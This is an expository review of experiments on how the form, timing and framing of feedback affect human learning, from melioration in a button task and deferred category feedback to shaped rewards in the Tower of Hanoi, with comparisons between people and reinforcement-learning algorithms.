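A student who presses only the long-run button would earn $10.67 on average over the session, and one who presses only the short-run button would earn $5.33. If a student mixes the two, the average chance of a reward is 2/3 − h/3, where h is the fraction of presses on the short-run button. A student who chooses by coin toss would therefore earn $8 on average.

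The screen showed students the reward from each press and their total winnings, though the total added no information beyond the individual rewards. They couldn't see how their last ten presses affected the next reward. Melioration is psychologists' term for the tendency to choose the option with the higher immediate reward even when this lowers the total reward.

This is a problem of credit assignment. The short-run button's gain of 1/3 equals five later losses of 1/15, so the long-run button looks better only to a learner who credits each press with more than five of the later rewards. Neth and colleagues simulated learners that differed in how many rewards they credited to each press. Those that counted only the immediate reward quickly came to prefer the short-run button. Among those that counted eight rewards, it took more than 200 presses for 80% to find the long-run button, and about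 10% never found it. The students' decisions to switch buttons or stay were related mainly to their last one or two results.

### Comparing earnings with the best possible

To draw attention to the later rewards, Neth and colleagues showed two of the three groups a message every ten presses. It gave one forecast for continuing with the same mixture of buttons and another for the optimal strategy, but didn't explain what that strategy was. The forecasts covered the next 20 presses for one group and the rest of the session for the other.

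The table shows the results for the ten students in each group. The last two columns give the number of students who favoured one button clearly more than chance would explain.

| Forecast | Long-run presses | Average winnings | Favoured long-run button | Favoured short-run button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | $7.27 | 1 | 8 |
| Next 20 presses | 46.3% | $7.81 | 2 | 7 |
| Rest of the session | 55.2% | $8.18 | 3 | 5 |

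The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. At least half the students in each group favoured the worse button, and two of the groups earned less on average than students choosing at random would be expected to earn.

Individual students differed widely from their group averages. In the group with the longest forecast, three students found the long-run button within the first 80 presses and used it for about 94% of the session. Once students began pressing it consistently, they rarely switched back. The forecasts may have helped these three, but one student in the group without forecasts also favoured the long-run button, and another switched to it late in the session. With ten students per group, the experiment was too small to show whether the forecasts made the difference.

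The length of the forecast could matter because it changes how large the possible gain looks. A student who has alternated between the buttons can expect to earn about 20 cents from the next 20 presses by continuing to alternate, and about 23 cents by switching to the long-run button. Near the start of the session, the same two strategies would earn about $7.90 and $10.50 over all the remaining presses.

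The forecasts replaced a form of feedback that had failed in an earlier experiment, reported by Neth, Sims and Gray in *Melioration Despite More Information*. In that experiment, 22 students each pressed the buttons 500 times for 3 cents per reward. After every 10 or every 100 presses, the screen showed what they had just earned beside what the optimal strategy would have earned. Nineteen students favoured the short-run button. Students averaged $6.77 with a comparison every 10 presses and $6.57 with one every 100, less than the roughly $7.50 they would have earned by tossing a coin to choose each button. Those who saw the comparison more often also switched buttons more often, on 36.7% of presses instead of 26.6%, although the optimal strategy involves no switching.

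Comparing rewards every ten presses can discourage the right choice. A student who presses only the short-run button earns 3.3 rewards per ten presses on average. If the student switches to the long-run button, the chance of a reward starts at 0 and rises by 1/15 with each press, so the first ten presses earn only 3.0 rewards. The next ten earn 6.7, but a student who judges the switch by the first comparison will probably abandon it. The later experiment therefore used forecasts of at least 20 presses.

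The comparison had other faults. It always gave the optimal earnings for ten presses as 20 cents, even when earlier choices had made that amount impossible to earn. A student could also earn 24 cents by luck and then read that the optimal strategy would have earned less.

### Amounts, losses and a defence of the students

Small changes to the payoffs can have a larger effect than these messages. Neth and colleagues summarise four experiments with a similar choice between two options, which Tunney and Shanks published in 2002. When the size of the payoff varied, people learned to choose the option that was better in the long run. When the payoff was a fixed amount that they either won or didn't, they tended to choose the short-run option. This tendency was weaker when the payoffs were losses, or when people could explore before the test.

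The difference between amounts and chances may arise because one exact payment can reveal more than one win or miss. If a button always paid its exact expected value, a student could see the payment fall after each short-run press. With wins and misses, the student would have to notice a change of 1/15 in the chance of winning. Around a 50% chance, a difference of that size equals two standard errors only after about 450 presses in each situation.

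The result with losses suggests that shifting every reward by the same amount can change what people choose if the shift turns gains into losses, even in a session of fixed length.

Many psychologists have taken melioration as evidence that people are impulsive or irrational, but Sims, Neth and colleagues argue in *Melioration as Rational Choice* that someone trying to maximise total winnings could reasonably make the same choices. A student in the button task doesn't know how many earlier presses matter. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten presses. The student would have to discover that only the number of presses of each button matters, which reduces the sequences to 11 situations, and then learn each button's chance of winning in each situation.

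Sims and colleagues built a statistical learner that considers all these possibilities and updates its beliefs after each reward. They gave it the records of 12 students who had played the same game for 800 presses. Seven of the students favoured the short-run button and three favoured the long-run button. After 400 presses, about half of the students had seen evidence suggesting that pressing only the long-run button was the worst strategy. When the learner made its own choices, it also came to favour the short-run button.

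The learner needed more than 20,000 random presses to discover that the long-run button was better, which would take a person almost 24 hours. One reason is that a random player makes ten long-run presses in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so it rarely experiences the best situation. Pressing the long-run button 75% of the time doesn't solve the problem, because the occasional short-run press then wins more than 80% of the time and looks even more attractive. A learner that usually repeated its previous press could learn the true rewards in about the time the students had.

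This analysis shows that melioration isn't proof of impatience. It is less convincing as an explanation of how students who received forecasts behaved, because they knew that a better strategy existed. They could have pressed one button 20 times, then the other 20 times, and compared the last ten results from each. On average, the long-run button would give 6.7 rewards and the other 3.3, and the long-run button would come out ahead about nine times in ten. But most students kept mixing the buttons. In most blocks of 20 presses, they used each one at least four times.

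The analysis also predicts which changes should help. Simulated learners improved about a hundred times faster when rewards depended on the last five presses instead of ten. They also did better when the task showed them which situation they were in. Sims and colleagues cite experiments in which explicit hints or cues such as indicator lights led people to choose the long-run option more often. Explanations did not eliminate melioration completely, however, so difficulty in learning may not be its only cause.

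### One result or a summary of thirty

In the button task, individual rewards are misleading because each depends on earlier choices. In many movement tasks, each result depends only on the current attempt, but the best place to aim depends on how much a person's attempts vary. A summary of many attempts should be useful in these tasks because it shows this variation directly.

In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) tested 120 people, who moved their eyes to a horizontal bar. Landing on one half of the bar earned points, and landing on the other half lost them. Gains and losses grew towards the centre, and each loss was twice as large as the corresponding gain. People with more variable eye movements had to aim further from the centre than people with precise ones.

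The experimenters divided the participants into six groups of 20. Three groups saw where their eyes had landed, and three saw their scores. Within each set of three, the groups received their feedback on different schedules:

- after every attempt, about that attempt
- after every 30 attempts, about those 30 (a blocked summary)
- after every attempt, about the last 30 (a rolling summary)

The summaries gave the average, the lowest and highest values, and the range of the middle half. Comparing the two summary schedules shows the effect of feedback frequency. Comparing the rolling summary with feedback on single attempts shows the effect of the number of attempts each report covers.

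People who saw their score for each attempt did best in the first 300 attempts. Their average score was about one standard deviation higher than that of people who saw each landing point, 1.26 standard deviations higher than with a rolling summary of scores, and 0.77 higher than with a blocked summary. The advantage over the blocked summary was no longer clear in the next 300 attempts, when the experimenters added random errors to the feedback.

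The group with individual scores also took more risks. They landed between the centre and their best region on 46.7% of attempts, and too far from the centre on 22.7%. The figures for everyone else were 30.1% and 35.5%. When the added errors made their movements appear more variable, participants aimed an average of 0.09 degrees further from the centre, about a third of the change needed.

Learners see a rolling summary as often as they would see individual scores, but they can't easily work out those scores from it, as they could from a running total. The summary is the average of the last 30 scores, so each attempt changes it by the difference between the newest score and the one that drops out, divided by 30. Judging by the payments, a typical attempt earned about three points, so replacing a zero with a typical score would raise the average by 0.1, the smallest change the display could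 show.

Landing points may have been less useful than scores because the bar had no visible centre, so a person whose eyes landed near the middle had to judge which half they had reached. Wolf and colleagues accept that marking the centre might have helped and that their statistical summaries may have been hard to use. However, displaying 50 landing points together had not improved performance in an earlier study either.

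### Does frequent feedback harm retention?

These results concern performance while people still receive feedback. Motor learning researchers have long debated the guidance hypothesis, which holds that frequent feedback helps people during practice but makes them depend on it, so they do worse when it stops. Suppose archers who learn the result of every shot score 80 in practice and 60 in a later test without feedback, while archers who learn the result of every tenth shot score 70 and 68. Feedback on every shot would then have improved practice scores but reduced retention.

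Wolf and colleagues report that experiments have found evidence both for and against the hypothesis that less frequent feedback improves retention, and that a recent meta-analysis found no clear evidence for it. This weakens the case for withholding feedback as a general rule, but doesn't show that frequent feedback is better for retention. Wolf and colleagues expect that people who learned from individual scores would keep their advantage without feedback, but they didn't test this.

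Wang, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible structure learning under uncertainty*, tested people without feedback in a task that involved prediction instead of movement. Participants watched sequences made up from four unfamiliar symbols. Each symbol had two possible successors, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. After 9 to 13 symbols, participants chose the symbol they expected next. They practised on 1,380 sequences over four days.

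The table compares groups that trained with different feedback. Improvement is the percentage-point change in a performance score between tests before and after training. Neither test gave feedback. The last column counts people who finished at least 10 points above guessing.

| Feedback during training | Improvement | People who learned |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong after each prediction | 33.2 | 17 of 18 |
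| Score after each block of 60 predictions | 23.5 | 13 of 18 |
| None | 19.0 | 12 of 15 |
| Random right or wrong | 8.6 | 10 of 18 |

Feedback on each prediction led to more improvement than no feedback. This advantage held in a test without feedback, the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis would predict. The gap between feedback on each prediction and block scores is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors. Block scores were not clearly better than no feedback. Ten people who had trained with block scores returned after four weeks and had kept most of their improvement, but the experimenters did not retest the other groups, so they could not compare long-term retention.

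People could learn without feedback because the sequences themselves showed which symbols tended to follow which. Random feedback was worse than none, presumably because it led people to doubt correct predictions.

The two kinds of informative feedback also favoured different strategies. A person who always chooses the more likely symbol is right 80% of the time, while one who copies the probabilities, choosing the likely symbol 80% of the time and the other 20%, is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the block score measured how closely a person's choices matched the probabilities in the sequences, so copying the probabilities earned a perfect 1 and always choosing the likely symbol earned only 0.8.

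People who received feedback on each prediction moved towards always choosing the likely symbol, while successful learners with block scores stayed close to copying the probabilities. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how often feedback arrived. The group with feedback on each prediction improved most between the tests before and after training, even though those tests used the same measure as the block scores, which didn't favour its strategy.

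### Six verdicts at once

Grouping feedback can also change which kinds of rule people can learn. In *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2013) compared two tasks in which people sorted rectangles of dots into two categories. One task required only a simple rule about a single feature. The other required combining the rectangle's size and dot density in a way that is hard to put into words. Some participants received feedback after each answer and others after every six. Grouping the feedback impaired learning of the combined categories but not of the simple rule.

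Smith and colleagues took this as evidence for two learning systems. One tests rules that people can state and keeps them in working memory, so it can learn from delayed feedback. The other gradually links what a person sees with a response, and needs feedback while the brain's record of both is still fresh. Smith and colleagues also report that people who had to learn the combined categories with deferred feedback turned to simple rules that didn't suit the task.

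Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. When feedback was deferred, participants heard a high tone for each correct answer in a group of six, followed by a low tone for each wrong one. This delayed the feedback and also effectively reduced it to one total per group. Participants who heard four high tones and two low ones could tell that four answers were right, but not which four.

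A total of this kind is still useful for testing a rule. Someone who sorts by the right feature will hear mostly high tones, while someone who sorts by an irrelevant feature will hear about as many low tones as high ones. But someone trying to learn each rectangle's category separately can't tell which answers to change. The harm could therefore come from the lost information as well as the delay.

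Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019), in *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, challenged the original conclusion. According to Edmunds and colleagues, they argued that the combined categories were harder simply because two features mattered instead of one. They tested a two-feature rule that people can state, such as "short, upright lines belong in category A, and all others in B". Deferred feedback harmed learning of this rule as much as learning of the combined categories.

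Le Pelley and colleagues had used lines instead of rectangles of dots, so Edmunds and colleagues tested both. The table shows accuracy in the last 100 of 600 answers.

| Stimuli and category | Feedback after each answer | Feedback after six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, one-feature rule | 85% | 84% |
| Dots, combined features | 82% | 71% |
| Lines, two-feature rule | 82% | 74% |
| Dots, two-feature rule (first test) | 76% | 72% |
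| Dots, combined features (first test) | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, two-feature rule (repeat) | 75% | 72% |
| Dots, combined features (repeat) | 82% | 70% |

Each side's stimuli produced results that supported that side. Deferred feedback harmed both kinds of category about equally with lines, but with dots it harmed the combined categories much more than the two-feature rule. Neither theory easily explains this difference. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that people may have used only one of the rule's two features when the stimuli were dots. Their lower accuracy with immediate feedback fits this suggestion, and it also left less room for deferred feedback to reduce accuracy.

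These averages probably understate how much deferring feedback impaired learning, because they leave out people who scored below 60% at the end. In the first test of dots with combined features, this cutoff removed 11 of the 20 people with deferred feedback but only 4 of the 22 with immediate feedback. A second way of excluding people who hadn't learned gave the same overall pattern.

### A delay of seven seconds

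Isolating the effect of delay requires separate feedback on each choice. In *Action or Stimulus*, Albrecht, Ghio and Bellebaum (2026) gave such feedback to 43 people who chose between two symbols by pressing a left or right button. Each choice earned 4 cents or lost 2 cents, and the result appeared after 1 or 7 seconds. In some of the long-delay sessions, tones marked the passing seconds.

The length of the delay had no overall effect on accuracy, either during learning or in tests without feedback. This makes it more plausible that lost information caused much of the harm in the category experiments. But in this experiment, unlike those, people could easily put what they had to learn into words, and the theory of two learning systems predicts that delay does little harm in such cases. A sample of 43 people is also too small to rule out a modest effect.

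The experiment also tested how people assign credit when the rewards don't show whether the button or the symbol matters. Suppose a left press was rewarded 80% of the time when symbol A was on the left, and either button was rewarded half the time when A was on the right. Always pressing left and always choosing A would both be rewarded (80 + 50)/2 = 65% of the time. The experimenters told one group that the reward depended on the button and the other that it depended on the symbol.

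People then made choices where the two explanations conflicted. On a scale from 0 (relying only on the symbol) to 1 (relying only on the button), the group told about buttons averaged 0.59 and the group told about symbols averaged 0.28. Both groups had the same reward probabilities, so the difference came from what they had been told. The symbol group's average was further from the midpoint, so people also seem to have found it more natural to credit the symbol.

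Delay did change the brain's response to feedback. An electrical signal over the front of the head usually differs between good and bad results. It differed clearly when feedback came after 1 second, but not after 7 seconds. In people who relied more on the button, however, it differed at both delays. People can therefore reach similar accuracy while processing the same feedback differently.

### Learning a two-step task without instructions

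Psychologists use a two-step task to study whether people learn how a task works or just repeat choices that earned a reward. As *Active inference and the two-step task* describes, each first choice leads to one of two situations with 70% probability and to the other with 30% probability. The person then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

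Suppose choice A usually leads to room 1 and choice B to room 2. A person chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in room 2 and receives a reward. A model-free learner, which simply repeats rewarded choices, will choose A again. A model-based learner will choose B, because it knows that B is more likely to lead back to room 2.

In one experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people chose between coloured shapes. The experimenters told them that their choice would affect which shapes appeared next, but not that only the colour mattered. As a group, they strongly tended to repeat rewarded choices and showed no sign of using the connections between the colour they chose and the shapes that followed. Nine of the 21 had a model-based score above zero, but chance would produce about that many if nobody had learned the connections. When asked to rate the shapes,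 another group that knew colour mattered gave ratings that reflected the connections, but the uninformed group did not.

People may also know the connections without using them. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, the experimenters recorded participants' mouse movements during a two-step task. The movements showed that people often knew which situation was coming next, even when they didn't use this knowledge in their first choices. One possible reason is that using uncertain connections brings little extra reward. When each first choice always leads to the same situation, model-based choices bring clearly more reward, so people have a stronger reason to make them.

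## Shaped feedback for people, and people and machines on the same tasks

In the two-step task, a poor first choice can still lead to a reward, and the screen doesn't show that the choice was a mistake. An experimenter who has worked out the best choices can point out each mistake as it happens. In a planning puzzle, this kind of feedback helped people a great deal, and some of the benefit remained after the feedback stopped.

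### Good and bad moves in the Tower of Hanoi

*Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava, 2023) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Participants began with ten four-disk puzzles. Each puzzle started with all the disks on the first peg, and the target was a random arrangement with the largest disk on another peg. Participants could use up to 1.5 times the minimum number of moves.

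The score for a solved puzzle was 10 × (moves allowed − moves used + 1). If a puzzle needed 10 moves, a participant was allowed 15 and would score 60 for solving it in 10 or 40 for solving it in 12. Participants then tried five puzzles with five disks, without any feedback on their moves. The table shows the results for five groups of 20 people.

| Feedback on the four-disk puzzles | Added to the score | Four-disk puzzles solved | Five-disk puzzles solved |
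|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58% | 28% |
| "Good" or "bad" after each move | +2 or −2 per move | 91.5% | 41% |
| The same verdict, only on request | −1 per request | 62% | 35% |
| A sub-goal | +5 for reaching it | 52.5% | 22% |
| A sub-goal and a verdict on each move | Both bonuses | 94% | 54% |

A good move was one that shortened the remaining route to the target. The sub-goal was to stack the three smaller disks on one peg, which frees the largest disk to move to its place.

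The points for good and bad moves are essentially potential-based, so participants couldn't earn extra by moving a disk back and forth. Every solution to a puzzle that needs ten moves earns a 20-point bonus, if a move that leaves the distance unchanged counts as neither good nor bad.

The high success rates in training are weak evidence of learning, because a participant could undo every bad move. The five-disk puzzles are a better test. The improvement over no feedback had a p-value of 0.039 for verdicts alone and 0.0007 for verdicts with a sub-goal. These p-values are probably too low, because the tests appear to count every puzzle as a separate observation, although each person solved five and some people are better at puzzles than others.

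The sub-goal alone didn't help. Gupta and colleagues suggest that having two targets confused people. Optional verdicts had little effect because people rarely asked for them, although they lost only one point for a request, compared with ten for a wasted move.

The experiment shows that people benefit from expert information about each move. It doesn't separate the effect of the feedback's form from the effect of this added information, because people can't tell from a final score which moves shortened the route.

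### Reward functions inferred from people's moves

Gupta and colleagues also used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to look for the rewards that would best explain how people played. This method infers a reward for each arrangement of the disks from a person's moves. It assumes that people usually choose better moves but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of a move is proportional to e raised to its long-run value, so a person choosing between two moves with values of 2 and 1 would choose the better one 73% of the time.

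For people without feedback, the inferred rewards were spread over many arrangements, including ones with the largest disk on the wrong peg. For people with feedback, the rewards were concentrated on arrangements with that disk on the correct peg and on the ones a player must pass through to get it there. These differences were much smaller when the researchers used only solved puzzles, so the maps of inferred rewards mostly show that people without feedback failed more often and aren't evidence that they valued the wrong arrangements.

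The researchers then compared four models of how people used the verdicts. The table shows the range of each model's AIC across six sets of puzzles, in the version that allowed only eight arrangements of rewards. AIC measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and a lower score is better.

| How the model uses a verdict | AIC |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30.5 to 44.0 |
| Adds it to the move's immediate reward | 30.6 to 44.1 |
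| Adds it to the move's long-run value | 21.3 to 27.7 |
| Uses only the verdict | 22.2 to 28.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that people treat a verdict as a sign of how good a move is in the long run. The models that add the verdict to the long-run value or rely on it entirely fit far better than the model that ignores it. But the comparison could hardly have favoured the model that adds the verdict to the immediate reward. Adding potential-based points to the reward does not change a far-sighted player's choices, so that model makes almost the same predictions as the one that ignores verdicts. In all six sets, the AIC values of these two models differ by about the penalty for one extra parameter.

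The model that uses only the verdict fits nearly as well as the best-fitting model, so some people may have followed the words "good" and "bad" without learning much about the puzzle. Gupta and colleagues note that such people could struggle once the feedback stops.

### Points that bring later losses forward

Potential-based points can also help people who pay too much attention to the next reward. In Neth and colleagues' button task, when someone presses the short-run button, a display could immediately subtract the 1.33 cents that the press will later cost, then add back 0.13 cents after each of the next ten presses, as the real losses occur. The adjustments cancel out, but they turn the button's immediate advantage of 0.67 cents into an equal disadvantage, so someone who considers only the next number would choose correctly.

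Psychologists have tried points of this kind in a flight-planning game, where people often miss the most profitable route because it includes a large loss. Points based on the true long-run values improved people's choices most, and points based on rough estimates helped less. A hand-made bonus for flying towards the most profitable city, which did not follow the shaping formula, did not clearly improve choices. Stars helped when they showed the sum of the reward and the adjustment, but not when people had to add the two themselves.

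As with the Tower of Hanoi, testing whether a person has learned to plan requires removing such points from the screen. While the points are shown, a person can choose well without planning, because the designer has already done the planning.

### Looser rules in the Game of Hidden Rules

Players of the Tower of Hanoi know the rules and have to plan, whereas players of the Game of Hidden Rules, which inspired the bucket game, have to discover the rule. Pulick and colleagues gave people boards with eight or nine pieces, in four shapes and four colours. A piece left play if the move was legal and returned to its place if it was not, so players learned at once whether each move was legal.

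They started with four strict rules:

- each shape has its own bucket
- each piece goes to the bucket nearest its quarter of the board
- the legal bucket alternates between bottom left and top right
- the legal bucket moves clockwise after each success

A random move is legal a quarter of the time under each of the four rules. About 25 people played each rule, for three to seven boards. The researchers recorded how many moves each person made before starting a streak of ten legal moves, which random play would produce about once in a million attempts.

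They compared these people with REINFORCE and with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. They ran each algorithm 50 times on every rule and counted its total errors. For both algorithms, the quadrant rule was easiest, followed by alternation, the clockwise rule and the shape rule. People found the rules about equally hard, except that alternation was slightly harder than the quadrant rule.

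Pulick and colleagues then loosened the rules. For example, in one version of the clockwise rule, every second piece could go into any bucket. Any strategy that solved the strict version still worked, and many others now worked too. The algorithms made fewer errors with every looser rule. People did not benefit in the same way, and the looser versions of the alternating and clockwise rules were harder for them.

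### Whether extra successes fit too many rules

Pulick and colleagues suggest that people try to deduce the rule, and that a looser rule gives them too many successes that fit too many possible rules. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a player's idea of the rule is unrelated to the real one, so the player's choices are effectively random. Under a strict rule, the player makes four moves without an error once in 256 times (¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼). If half the buckets are legal at each move, this happens once in 16 times, so the player takes longer to reject the idea.

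The next table gives this chance for each looser rule, assuming the player picks pieces at random. The last column gives the p-value from a test of whether people found the looser rule harder than the strict one.

| Looser rule | Wrong idea survives four moves | p-value for people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between either bottom bucket and either top bucket | 1 in 16 | 0.014 |
| Clockwise, every second move free | 1 in 16 | 0.001 |
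| Clockwise, two moves in every four free | 1 in 16 | Below 0.001 |
| Two buckets for each shape | 1 in 16 | 0.620 |
| One shape free | 1 in 27 | 0.496 |
| Two quadrants free | 1 in 7 | 0.322 |

The explanation can't be complete, because wrong ideas are just as hard to rule out when each shape has two buckets, and harder when two quadrants are free, yet people showed no clear difficulty with either. With groups of about 25, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the contrast with the sequence rules is large.

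The looser rules that caused trouble all have a hidden state that changes after each success. Under a shape rule, a player who has put a star in one bucket can try the next star in another. Under a sequence rule, each success advances the sequence, so the player has to keep track of the current step and wait for the same step to recur before trying another bucket. A free move makes this harder because it never produces the error that would show which buckets are illegal. This would explain why extra successes do more harm in a sequence, but the experiment didn't test it.

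People may also have had a different goal from the algorithms. They were asked to guess the rule after each board, which may have encouraged them to look for the exact rule when any strategy without errors would do. The algorithms gained nothing from identifying the exact rule. Their discount factor was 0.001, so they learned almost entirely from whether the current move was legal, and a looser rule gave them more actions that worked.

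The way the researchers measured success makes the result for people more convincing, because luck should have made the looser alternating rule look easier. Under that rule, a random player has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten legal moves in a row, about a thousand times the chance under the strict rule.

### Praise as a message

In these tasks, a program calculated the feedback. When people give feedback, they may not mean for the learner to add up their rewards. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path to a house in four steps and stay out of the garden.

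Suppose its owner gives the dog 1 point for each correct step and takes away 0.5 for a step back along the path.

| Route | Points |
|---|---|
| Straight to the house | 4 |
| One step back and forward again on the way | 4.5 |
| Ten steps back and forward again on the way | 9 |

If the dog maximises points and has unlimited time, it will never go into the house, just as the agent in the corridor kept stepping right and back for its bonus. The owner could prevent this by taking away a full point for each step back, or by rewarding the dog only when it reaches the house.

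The same praise works well for a dog that treats it as information about whether a step was correct. Suppose this dog assumes that its owner praises 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. If it starts with even odds that a step is correct, the odds are 9 to 1 after one praise and 81 to 1 after two. It has no reason to go back for more praise. But if the owner rewarded only the arrival, this dog would learn little about the earlier steps.

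In the experiment, 39 people watched a different dog take each of 24 possible steps and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The researchers also asked which combinations of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback at all. Judged by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had rewarded at least one loop. One six-step loop, which went through the garden and back to the start, earned an average total of 1.2 points, when the highest reward for a single step was 1.

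About 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while another 16 responded mainly to where the dog was, so they also praised it for walking the wrong way along the path. A learner that took this praise as approval of each step would misunderstand these teachers too.

People might have used treats as incentives and words as messages, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 other people. Half could use only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, and half could use only scolding and praise. A loop was rewarded by 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

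Because each step involved a new dog, participants could not see a dog exploit a loop. In later experiments, Ho and colleagues had people teach dogs that improved over time and algorithms that learned from the feedback. They again found that people had a strong tendency to use feedback as a message. An earlier conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, reached the same conclusion about feedback given during learning.

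People also seem to expect others to interpret punishment in this way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. An algorithm that adds up human praise and blame may therefore go wrong even when the teacher is careful and consistent.

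### Teaching in words

Given the choice, teachers say more than "good" or "bad". In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 104 learners with teachers who could send them any message. Each pair played ten rounds with different layouts. In each round, the learner steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values.

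Teachers judged the learner's behaviour in 63% of rounds, described which objects were valuable in 34%, and said where the learner should have gone in 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

These messages carry different information. "Good job" applies to everything the learner has just collected, so the learner still has to work out which objects deserved the praise. "Pink squares are valuable" identifies those objects and also applies to the next layout. The researchers built a program that converted each message into positive or negative scores for particular colours and shapes. Its most successful version earned 58.2% of the maximum on 100 test layouts after learning from descriptions alone. It earned 50.4% after learning only from praise and criticism, and 31.7% after learning only from instructions about where to go.

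This version also made two assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid, treating a neutral mention of an object as a recommendation and lowering its estimates for features the teacher didn't mention. With live human teachers, it earned 42.8% of the maximum over ten rounds, compared with 34.7% for a version without these assumptions and 44.3% for human learners.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

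Unlike the program, the human learners saw their score after each round. Some of the small gap between them may come from this extra information rather than a better understanding of the messages.

The Game of Hidden Rules had more differences of this kind:

| | People | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Shapes, colours and familiar patterns such as clockwise order | Random starting weights |
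| Instructions | An explanation of the game, though not the rule | None |
| Practice | 3 to 7 boards | 4,000 boards for DQN, 60,000 for REINFORCE |
| Record of earlier moves | Memory, helped by ticks on cleared pieces | The last six successful moves |
| Use of the feedback | Read it on the screen | Adjusted their weights to increase reward |
| Measure | Moves before a streak of ten | Total errors |

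Because of these differences, we can't tell from the results who learns better overall. The main finding is more reliable because Pulick and colleagues compared each learner with itself, measuring how its performance changed when they loosened a rule. A general advantage in practice or memory would affect performance on both versions of the rule.

An advantage that helps with only one kind of rule can still distort such a comparison. People recognise a star wherever it is, but the algorithms' input had a separate entry for each shape in each cell, so nothing in it indicated that stars in different corners were the same shape. This probably explains why the shape rule was hardest for the algorithms. The clockwise rule is easier for someone who already knows what clockwise means. DQN was also barred from repeating a failed move until its next success, while people had to remember their failures.

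Instructions can matter as much as the reward. In Albrecht and colleagues' experiment, people who faced the same reward probabilities gave more credit to the button or to the symbol depending on what the experimenters had told them. A language model's prompt can likewise explain the task, but an algorithm that starts from random weights has no equivalent of instructions. A fairer comparison would give a person and a language model the same instructions, history of moves and number of attempts.

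The experimenter could then remove or scramble only the scores, as Kwon and colleagues did with language models, to see how much each learner relies on the reward. For people, the experimenter would also need to hide other signs of success, such as a piece disappearing from the board.
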